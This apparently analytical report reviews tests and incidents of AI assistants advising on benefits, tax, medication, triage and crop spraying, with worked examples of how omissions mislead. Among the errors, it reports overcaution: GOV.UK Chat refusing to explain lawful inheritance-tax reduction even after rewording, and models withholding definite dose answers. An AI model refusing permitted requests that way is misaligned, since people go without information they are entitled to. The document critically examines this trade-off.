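Each test involves three models. The model under test answers the question. GPT-5.5 plays the client and holds back some of the facts. For instance, it may ask whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana and give the size of the bonus only later. Claude Opus 4.7 then marks each criterion as met or not met. Twelve models took the test under four conditions: with web search, with a conversation in which they could ask follow-up questions, with both, and with neither.

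| Share of criteria met, June 2026 | Neither | Web search | Follow-up questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.6% | 40.6% | 60.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.2% | 35.7% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 34.7% | 32.1% | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.5% | 41.0% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 18.9% | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 28.2% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 58.4% |

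Conversation raised scores by about 25 points on average, and search by about 5. Vals AI compares this to casework, where a good interview is the most useful tool. Search lowered the scores of two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1 Fast. The number of searches mattered little. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and met 56.6 percent of the criteria, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and met 68.1 percent.

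Part of the gain from conversation may come from the way the test works. In Vals AI's published sample, the client asks how long leftover benefits stay on her card after her case closes in Missouri. The simulated client's instructions include the answer, which is that Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, whether or not she uses the card. They also list points that a good reply should make, such as the notice she will get and the risk of theft from a large balance. A client who already knows what the reply should contain can steer the assistant towards it. A longer conversation also gives the assistant more chances to mention each point. GPT-5.5, which plays the client, followed its instructions 99.89 percent of the time, but a real client usually doesn't know which exceptions to ask about. The gain for real people is probably smaller than 25 points.

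The score measures the share of criteria met, not the share of correct answers. In the Missouri sample, the assistant could not establish which of two federally permitted methods the state uses. It disclosed this and advised the client to spend each deposit within nine months, which is safe under either method. That conversation met three of five criteria and scored 60 percent, although a client who followed the advice would have lost nothing. Another answer could get the income limit wrong but meet the other six of seven criteria and score 86 percent.

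Nor does a score of 77 percent mean that 77 answers in 100 are complete. If a question has seven criteria and a model meets each with a probability of 0.77, independently of the others, it will meet all seven with a probability of

0.77^7 ≈ 0.16

Failures cluster on hard questions here too, so the true figure probably lies well above 16 percent and well below 77.

The judge also makes mistakes. Vals AI compared the judge's verdicts with those of SNAP experts on 124 criteria, and they agreed on 100 (80.6 percent). In 15 cases the judge failed an answer that the experts passed, and in 7 it did the reverse, so it was somewhat too strict and the scores may be a few points low. The three other models that Vals AI tried as judges did about equally well. A judge from the same company as several of the leading models might favour their style, and a check on 20 outputs from a single model is too small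 to rule this out.

By October 2026 the leaderboard covered 50 models, with Claude Opus 5 first at 76.93 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 second at 74.90 percent. The best score in June had been 68.1 percent. Vals AI tests newer models only with both aids, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better knowledge rather than better searching or questioning. Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6 Sol, for example, met 56.6 percent of the criteria, fewer than GPT-5.5.

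These scores also take time and money. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per question. Few people would wait that long, and someone on food assistance is unlikely to pay for the strongest models. Cost may be easier to reduce than time, since MiMo V2.6 Pro now slightly exceeds June's best score for 8 cents a question but takes 37 minutes.

Models scored lowest on topics such as denials (41.2 percent) and fraud (41.5 percent), but these averages come from only three and six questions, respectively. The results on income (54.8 percent over 43 questions) and household composition (55.1 percent over 22) are better supported, and both are below the overall average. The SNAP experts who reviewed the answers noticed that models struggled when the rule depended on a local office's procedure, when Congress had recently changed the law, and when several rules had to be combined. Some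 of the difficulty comes from limited access to the rules. For example, the assistant in the Missouri sample reported that the state's internal policy memos were password-protected.

Vals AI concludes that nothing in its results suggests people should trust AI with benefits guidance. That goes a little further than the data, because the benchmark has no human score for comparison, and nobody knows what share of the criteria a state helpline or a caseworker would meet. (A later section covers separate experiments on caseworkers who use AI.) Still, a client who relies on a general chatbot for a SNAP question should expect it to miss something that an expert would have told her.

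### British questions answered from memory

In Britain, the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, ran a larger test with researchers at NASA and several universities. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collected text from 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and reference answers from it. The questions imitate posts on forums such as Reddit, and each is attributed to an invented person with a given age, education, income and region. The full set has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs, but the researchers tested seven models on 7,355 of them and the four OpenAI models that run as ChatGPT on only 500. None of the models could search the web.

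A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked every claim against the reference answer. The score, called F1@K, combines two quantities:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This measure can fail to penalize the omissions that matter most to claimants. Suppose the reference answer contains five facts, one of them a deadline. The assistant makes ten claims that restate the other four facts in different words and omit the deadline. The reference supports all ten claims, so precision is 1. Recall is 10/5, which the cap reduces to 1, so the answer gets a perfect score. The measure also penalizes the assistant for including a true and useful fact that the reference lacks.

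With those limits in mind, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The spread of scores is more useful to a claimant than the average. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. Together with the spread that Majithia and colleagues report, these figures imply that at least three quarters of its answers scored about 0.86 or more, while the worst quarter averaged less than 0.5. A claimant who has had several good answers from such an assistant therefore has little reason to suspect that a later answer is poor.

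Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes wrong answers, including one about Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. The answer, from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, was that a carer could get the payment only if the child had died, and that other benefits for the child would rule her out. In fact, a claimant normally has to qualify for Child Benefit to get Guardian's Allowance.

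The models almost never declined to answer. Measured abstention rates ranged from zero to 1.4 percent, and most were too low to distinguish from the detector's errors. The models also wrote far too much, making 5 to 17 more claims per answer than the official text. Asking for shorter answers may not fix this, because when the researchers showed the models three short examples to imitate, six wrote less, but five of those six scored lower.

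The Open Data Institute concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" on such questions. That is true when an assistant wrongly tells someone they are eligible and they end up in debt, but a refusal is also a loss to someone with nowhere else to ask. The test doesn't show whether the models could have recognised their worst answers and withheld only those, so it can't establish when refusing is better than answering.

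### GOV.UK Chat

An assistant that answers only from official guidance should do better than one that works from memory. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots of the British government's assistant. In the larger one, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. Later, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks through the GOV.UK app. The accuracy score rose from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark to 90 percent across all topics, which the team attributes to its data scientists' work and better underlying models. The latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models.

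Subject experts and automated tools rated the answers, and they called an answer accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers addressed only parts of a question, so the 10 percent includes incomplete answers as well as false ones, though an omission can do as much harm as a false statement. The 90 percent excludes questions that the assistant left unanswered, which a later section discusses.

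The government rated its own product and published one figure for all topics, so accuracy on benefits could be higher or lower than on passports. The report also states that GOV.UK Chat outperforms widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it gives no scores for those assistants. The 90 percent can't be compared with the 77 percent on SNAP, because the tests used different questions about different countries, and one counted answers that met a whole standard while the other counted individual criteria.

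The assistant opened to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If one answer in ten was inaccurate, up to 1,500 of those answers had something missing or wrong.

### The childcare question

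LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that Dan Neidle, a tax expert and the founder of Tax Policy Associates, found a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat almost immediately. He asked whether a £1,000 pay rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his right to Tax-Free Childcare. The assistant replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit", but the scheme has a limit of £100,000.

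The £1,000 rise takes the man's salary to exactly £100,000, and the scheme excludes parents whose income is above that figure. If he has no other income, he remains eligible, so the assistant reached the right conclusion for a false reason. It would have passed a test that checked only its yes-or-no answer.

Now suppose he also has £50 of interest from an ordinary savings account. Interest counts towards the limit, so his income is £100,050 and he no longer qualifies. With two children, he could lose up to £4,000 a year because of that £50. A pension contribution of £100 would bring him back under the limit, because the rules deduct it from his income. A good answer would have included the limit, the fact that he was exactly at it, and what to add and subtract. The answer he got gave him no reason to work this out, or to consider how his next pay rise would affect his eligibility.

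The income limit is on GOV.UK, so a gap in the collection can't explain the mistake. The search may have retrieved a passage about the scheme that didn't mention income, and the model may have wrongly inferred from this that there was no limit. Leung and colleagues' system made the same kind of error about the company's fundraising.

The government emphasises that the assistant provides information and does not attempt to give advice. Neidle objected that it "gives the impression it provides advice", and he is surely right about this example. Someone who asks whether he will remain eligible and is told yes, with a reason, has for his purposes received advice. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told The Times that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context". The account of the pilots contains no score for call-centre staff on the same questions, so the public cannot check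 his claim.

Which?, the British consumer organisation, tried the assistant on tax questions that its readers often ask. The assistant refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the tester reworded the question. It got the basics of tax on rental income right, including the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the date for registering. But it didn't say that a landlord must choose between that allowance and deducting actual expenses, or mention new digital reporting rules for landlords with incomes over £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, the assistant explained them in detail, with the right thresholds and dates.

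The information was in the collection, and the assistant could use it when someone named the subject. But people who ask about benefits often don't know which rule to ask about. The carer in the running example will ask whether she earns too much, but she will ask about pension deductions only if she already knows they exist. We can't tell from one journalist's handful of questions how often this happens, but the pattern fits the incomplete answers in the government's own pilots.

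### Official assistants in the United States

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a single chatbot for federal services. It draws on roughly 29,000 government websites and uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. For now it only provides information, including on eligibility and deadlines. Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that there are plans for it to handle forms, applications and renewals from 2027. A mistake by the chatbot could then end up in a person's benefit claim.

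There appears to be no published test yet of how accurately America.gov's chatbot advises on benefits. The closest is CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, for which the physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions. She reported no errors in its explanations of enrolment periods for Medicare's drug plans or appeals in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. On insulin, it said that "most" Medicare drug plans cap the price at $35 a month and told the user to check whether hers took part. That described a voluntary pilot from 2021, but Congress extended the cap to every Medicare drug plan in 2022. A patient who believed the answer might change plans unnecessarily or accept a higher bill.

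Gounder also found a flaw in how the assistant chooses between official pages. It told her it prefers the agency in charge of a programme, then the most recent source. This usually works, but it fails when a court has suspended the newest rule. On hepatitis B vaccination for newborns, the assistant followed a December 2025 recommendation that a federal judge had put on hold in March, and it never mentioned the ruling. Courts also suspend changes to benefits, so an assistant with the same preference could tell people they had lost a benefit they still had.

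Many benefit questions also fall outside federal guidance. *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze News, describes an informal trial in which America.gov mostly handled federal questions and could not state for certain which states require a Social Security number to renew a driving licence. This is a serious gap for food assistance or Medicaid, where much of the answer depends on the state.

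States are building their own assistants. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some now use chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' eligibility questions, while advocates complain that there is little evidence of safeguards. Connecticut's chatbot, Laurel, also pre-screens people for food, cash and health programmes, according to the Connecticut Department of Social Services' *Say Hello to Your New DSS Chatbot Assistant!*. Pre-screening can spare people a pointless application, but anyone who uses it could be wrongly told they are ineligible. Neither page gives an accuracy rate.

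AARP, an organisation for older Americans, made some test calls to the Social Security Administration's telephone bot, which it describes as an unscientific test. On some calls, the bot could not answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits. On others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme with different eligibility rules.

New York's MyCity chatbot is the best-known failure in this field, though the city built it for business owners and it ran on much older technology than today's assistants. It opened in 2023 on Microsoft's Azure AI system. TechRadar's *Mayor Mamdani to axe NYC chatbot for giving false and dangerous responses* recounts how reporters from The Markup and The City found in 2024 that it told landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which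 are illegal. A landlord who followed this advice could have denied a home to a family that never saw the chatbot's answer.

Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* describes another test, in which the chatbot correctly recited the rules on reporting tips but wrongly concluded from them that employers may keep a share. The city added disclaimers and limited the questions the chatbot would take, but it reportedly kept giving harmful answers. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city has since shut it down, and VICE's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* reports that its old address now shows only a notice sending visitors to the city's main website.

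## Advice on medication

A claimant who loses money to a wrong answer can sometimes get it back through an appeal or a backdated payment, but someone who takes too much of a medicine may be ill within hours, so a correction the next day comes too late. Many people could have a question about a dose in any given week. In a survey of 21,000 US adults cited in *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026), 29.4 percent had taken paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) in the past seven days and 22.3 percent had taken ibuprofen.

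### How advice on a medicine goes wrong

An assistant can state the wrong dose or approve one that is too high. In a case that Kousar and colleagues took from Reddit, someone asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved it because the total was 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum. It did not check the single-dose limit, which was 1,000 mg under the test's rules.

A standard dose can also be wrong for the person asking, because of her weight, age or kidneys. The kidneys remove many drugs from the blood. When someone takes a drug regularly, its average level in the blood settles at

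average level = amount absorbed per hour / clearance

Suppose a drug leaves the body only through the kidneys, and an 85-year-old woman's clearance (the volume of blood her body clears of the drug each hour) is 40 percent of the usual figure. The standard dose then gives her 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times the usual level of the drug in her blood. An assistant that doesn't ask about her kidneys will quote the standard dose, which is correct for most adults but too high for her.

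An interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect of another. Ibuprofen, for example, raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A contraindication is a condition that rules a medicine out, as late pregnancy does for ibuprofen. There are too many of both for anyone to remember. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 28,781 interactions and 6,725 contraindications, collected to test models in simulated consultations. But even a complete list does not help if the user never mentions taking warfarin, and someone buying a painkiller at the supermarket may not think to mention it.

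Advice to stop or replace a medicine carries risks. A woman who takes tablets for epilepsy may read an accurate list of side effects and stop taking the tablets that night, and sudden withdrawal can cause seizures. A substitute can also cause harm, as in the bromide poisoning described below.

Finally, an assistant can answer a question about medicine but miss an emergency. For example, a man who has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief may ask how many more puffs he can take, even though he needs urgent care.

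Wrong doses are usually false statements, while the other errors are mostly omissions.

### How a unit error changes a dose

Take an invented medicine, drug X, with figures that apply to no real drug. A child should get 3 micrograms for each kilogram of body weight. This child weighs 20 kg, and the liquid contains 50 micrograms per millilitre, so

volume = (3 × 20) / 50 = 1.2 mL

A single slip can change the result in several ways.

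| Slip | Calculation | Volume | Multiple of the right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 50 | 1.2 mL | 1 |
| The parent types "44", meaning pounds, and the model assumes kilograms | (3 × 44) / 50 | 2.64 mL | 2.2 |
| The answer gives teaspoons (5 mL each) instead of millilitres | 1.2 × 5 | 6 mL | 5 |
| The model converts 60 micrograms to 0.6 mg instead of 0.06 mg | 600 / 50 | 12 mL | 10 |
| The model reads micrograms as milligrams | 60,000 / 50 | 1,200 mL | 1,000 |

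The thousandfold error is probably the least dangerous here, because no parent would try to give a child more than a litre of medicine. But 2.64 mL looks as plausible as the correct dose of 1.2 mL, and the model can reach it without any mistake in arithmetic if the child's weight is given without a unit. Asking whether the weight is in pounds or kilograms before calculating would prevent this error.

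### An early test of a search chatbot

In *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (2024), Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot ten common patient questions about each of 50 widely prescribed drugs. Compared with the patient information on Drugs.com, the answers were 76.7 percent complete on average.

Experts also rated the potential harm of only 20 of Copilot's 500 answers. According to Scimex's *Don't ditch your human GP for Dr Chatbot quite yet*, they considered that 22 percent could lead to death or severe harm and 42 percent to mild or moderate harm. These percentages don't show how often Copilot's advice on drugs was dangerous overall. The chatbot is also at least two years old.

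### Questions about everyday painkillers

Kousar and colleagues tested newer and older models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people used US product labels to judge whether each proposed dose was permitted, prohibited or impossible to assess without more information, and they agreed on 222 questions. One questioner asked whether he could take another 500 mg because the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough. The right answer was that it depends, because he didn't say when he had taken the first dose.

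Eight models each answered every question five times, and the most common answer counted as the model's answer. The researchers ran the test first with the question alone, then with a sheet of label facts added to the prompt. The table shows the results for five of the models and how the label facts changed them.

| Model | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognised |
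|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% → 67.0% | 14.9% → 14.9% | 78.6% → 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% → 65.7% | 22.8% → 28.9% | 69.0% → 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% → 57.0% | 48.2% → 40.4% | 9.5% → 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% → 57.0% | 14.0% → 14.9% | 57.1% → 40.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% → 46.5% | 60.5% → 48.2% | 7.1% → 9.5% |

A program that always answered "no" would be 49.6 percent accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety. Without the label facts, GPT-4o-mini and the much newer GPT-5.6-terra were about equally accurate, but the older model approved three times as many prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra was more cautious but not much better at applying the rules. It clearly rejected only 48 percent of the prohibited doses. It neither approved nor rejected another 37 percent, and someone in pain who is told "it depends" may well take the tablets.

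The label sheet imitates a RAG system whose search never fails. All eight models became more accurate with it, but the median change in false approvals was zero, and six models became worse at recognising missing information. Perhaps a model given a rule in the prompt is more likely to apply it to whatever numbers the question contains. Retrieving the official label should help prevent invented dose limits, but the assistant still has to work out what the person has already taken and when.

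All eight models gave fewer false approvals when they had a checklist telling them to look at earlier doses, timing and missing information. GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9 percent because it rarely gave a definite answer. With both the checklist and the label facts, GPT-5.6-terra still approved about one prohibited dose in eight.

Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple rule engine to apply the dosing rules, which are short. It picked out drugs, doses and times by matching patterns in the text, but it could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. A form with separate boxes for the product, the amount and the time would make these details much easier to extract, though people also make mistakes when filling in forms.

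Users are unlikely to spot the errors themselves. GPT-5.6-terra answered each question five times, and on average 93.6 percent of its answers to the same question agreed, so asking again would rarely expose a mistake. The models' stated confidence was also almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

The test may overstate the risk from a strong current chatbot. Five of the eight models are older, fairly small open models, and none could ask a follow-up question. A doctor might also allow some of the prohibited doses, since the label for Extra Strength Tylenol, a US brand of paracetamol, limits the dose to 3,000 mg a day.

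### What medical answers leave out

Many medical questions call for several actions, and an answer can do harm by leaving one out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured such harm with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A good answer to one of these questions might involve medicines, tests, referrals and follow-up.

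Three doctors rated each possible action in a case, usually dozens, from 1 to 9. An answer counted as having the potential for severe harm if it recommended an action that all three rated 1 or left out one that all three rated 9. Wu and colleagues used LLMs to match the answers to the rated actions. The LLMs' results agreed with doctors' marking about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another.

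The study's 2026 version tested 20 LLMs and four clinical RAG tools. Their answers had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best as a group. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

One case shows how a harmful recommendation can look careful. A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving her drugs to dampen the reaction, then a slower infusion with close monitoring, and warned that a second reaction could be worse.

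The strict marking probably inflates the number of omissions. The software often gave no credit for a step that an answer only implied, and many of the missing steps concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor would fill in such gaps but a patient often couldn't, so strict marking is more reasonable when the reader is a patient. Patients also tend to leave out details that the doctors in these cases supplied. But these questions were hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and most questions from the public are presumably easier. The study therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of consumer chatbots.

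Wu and colleagues also calculated that taking no action could cause the patient severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems. The comparison is fair for someone with no access to care, but these patients already had a doctor.

Every model also did worse when the researchers made small changes in wording that should not affect the advice. The general LLMs did better when a prompt asked for complete recommendations, though few patients would know to add one.

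The subject of a question can matter as much as the model. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 while Claude Opus averaged 0. GPT-5.2 scored 0 or 1 on eight of the ten scenarios in another group.

### When the person needs urgent care

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, suggests how urgently someone should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms. The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency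 department immediately. Three doctors had set the correct level using clinical guidelines.

ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent). All 64 responses concerned just two conditions.

| Condition | Responses that underrated the emergency |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
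| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The assistant made all five of its errors on this condition when it had the patient's laboratory results, so more information did not prevent them. In the asthma case, the assistant recognised rising carbon dioxide as a warning sign but then discounted it, partly because the man could still speak in full sentences. A further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta contained no such errors.

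The researchers also tested messages from people thinking about suicide. When a 27-year-old wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. The banner appeared in none of the responses when the same message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his danger.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the 52 percent depends heavily on the test's design. They gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models underrated the urgency in 17 percent of responses when they had to choose a letter, as in the original test. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely,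 the figure rose to 50 percent. It was 21 percent when the models had to choose a letter for the same rewritten cases.

The free-text answers scored badly mainly because two LLM judges had to reduce each one to a single level of urgency. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The judges often counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Such advice can be safe, but only if the patient reads the whole answer and goes to the emergency department when it says she should.

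A doctor who reviewed a sample of these answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. If that doctor is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors may have been defensible. But this is one doctor's view against the judgement of three, and the five errors on ketoacidosis are harder to excuse. The six models sent every ketoacidosis patient to an emergency department when they had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show that its answers were safe.

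More recent models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers three models, with 150 answers from each to questions about breathing and lung problems. Among the 50 high-risk answers from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Stated confidence does not help identify such errors either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 answers that underrated an emergency came with high confidence.

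These tests all used written cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to fare no better, because they leave out symptoms and misapply advice. A later section describes an Oxford trial with members of the public. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team also plans to study medication safety.

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), and the British government says GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to give advice. Neither statement helps a user who is wrongly told to wait two days.

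### The bromide poisoning

In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide. He arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon developed hallucinations and paranoia (Dolan, 2025, *His psychosis was a mystery*). He had bromism, a now rare illness caused by long exposure to bromide.

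404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes a report by doctors that a man bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months "after consultation with ChatGPT". This establishes the order of events but not what the chatbot wrote, which only the conversation itself could show. The chatbot may have recommended bromide as a food, which would be false and dangerous advice. It may instead have named bromide as a chemical substitute for chloride, which is true in some industrial uses, without warning him not to eat it. Or he may have had the idea already and received no warning. The last two would be omissions rather than false recommendations.

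The case shows that someone can consult a chatbot, make a dangerous substitution and continue it for months before a doctor intervenes. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. It also can't prove that the patient would have avoided bromide without ChatGPT. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says that some headlines sensationalised a less dramatic journal article.

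Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms. OpenAI also said at the time that it was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. In a separate statement reported by Fortune (2026), the company said that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional legal or medical advice". Such a warning helps a user who takes it as a reason to call a pharmacist, but it does little for someone who doesn't realise that his question about salt is a medical one.

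### Comparison with doctors and pharmacists

The best evidence that current models can match doctors also comes from Wu and colleagues. They asked 101 generalist doctors in the US to write plans for six of the study's cases each. Every doctor worked on two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The doctors scored higher with access to AI, but even those who used it scored below the leading models working alone.

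By this measure, the best models wrote better plans than generalists for difficult outpatient cases. But the measure rewards completeness, and a busy doctor may not write down a step she would take routinely. LLMs also generated the initial list of possible actions that the specialists rated, which could favour answers written by LLMs. The doctors could not examine or question the patients, which removed much of the advantage they have in person.

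No pharmacists took part, although a pharmacist would be a more natural comparison for a question about combining two medicines. Kousar and colleagues' painkiller test has no human score. A pharmacist reading the same Reddit messages might approve far fewer of the prohibited doses, mainly because she could ask when the person took the last tablet.

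## Advice on crops and farm schemes

An agronomist usually needs more facts to advise on a crop than a pharmacist needs to answer a question about painkillers. The farmer may not know some of these facts, such as how acidic her soil is or which insect is eating her beans.

### What the right answer depends on

The farmer in the first section finds insects on her beans and asks what she may spray. An adviser has to identify the insect first, because a product that kills aphids may not harm caterpillars, and some insects on bean plants eat the pests. The adviser can then look for a product that is legal on beans and check its label.

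Suppose a pesticide's label requires 14 days between the last spray and the harvest. A farmer who grows dry beans and is two months from harvest can use it. A farmer who grows green beans picks them twice a week, so she would have to throw away about four pickings or sell beans with too much pesticide on them. "You can use this on beans" is true for both farmers, but it will harm the second if she hears nothing else.

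Good crop advice also depends on the variety, growth stage, soil and weather. Nitrogen fertiliser helps young maize on most soils, but heavy rain the next day can wash much of it away. Collis and colleagues add three more factors: what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied, and which inputs she can find and afford.

Even the sprayer changes the answer. The amount of product that reaches a hectare is

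product per hectare = (product per tank / tank volume) × water per hectare

Suppose the right dose of another invented product is 400 mL per hectare. A farmer with a knapsack sprayer uses about 300 litres of water per hectare, so she should put 20 mL in each 15-litre tank. A drone might spread only 15 litres over the same hectare. If it were filled with the knapsack mixture, it would apply only 20 mL, a twentieth of the dose, and the insects would survive. The drone needs 400 mL in its 15 litres, but a farmer who used that mixture in a knapsack sprayer would apply 8 litres per hectare, 20 times too much.

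An assistant can avoid some of these errors by asking questions before it answers. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, an assistant for Indian farmers that works in Hindi and English by text or speech. It establishes what the farmer wants and collects the context before it searches its database. Asking helps only when the farmer knows the answers. If she mistakes mites for aphids, the assistant may recommend the wrong spray even though she answers every question honestly.

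### The sesame field in Chuzhou

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu reportedly lost 150 mu (10 hectares, or about 25 acres) of sesame seedlings in Chuzhou, in China's Anhui province, after he followed an AI app's advice on what to spray. One of the fuller accounts is 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), credited to Lychee News, whose reporter read Wu's conversation with the app.

On 10 July Wu asked how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. The app produced a complete plan for spraying a hundred mu from the air with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate. Wu sprayed the whole field by drone. The next day the weeds and the sesame were both dying, and Wu said the sesame died faster. When he asked the app why, it gave fomesafen as the cause.

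The chemistry makes this plausible. Haloxyfop kills grasses by blocking an enzyme they need to make fats, and most broadleaf plants have a form of the enzyme that it doesn't affect. Fomesafen works mainly on broadleaf plants. It blocks a step in chlorophyll production, and the compounds that build up react with light and oxygen and destroy the plant's cells, often within a day or two. Soybean and sesame are both broadleaf plants, but soybean survives because it breaks fomesafen down quickly, a protection sesame lacks.

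The two herbicides suit a soybean field, where one kills the grasses and the other the broadleaf weeds. The app may have applied advice for soybeans to sesame. Its support staff told the reporter that the app has no knowledge base of its own and compiles public information from the web, and that they would look for the page the advice came from. An agricultural technician said that farmers can use fomesafen in some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but that spraying the whole field will kill the crop. The plan was therefore wrong both in choosing fomesafen for sesame and in applying it by drone, which sprays the whole field.

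Wu had used the app for more than a year. He doubted it at first, but its answers about when to spray and fertilise seemed sound, and he gradually came to follow it completely. Such a record is weaker evidence than it feels. If an app gave harmful answers to 5.8 percent of questions, the chance of 50 harmless answers in a row would be

0.942^50 ≈ 0.05

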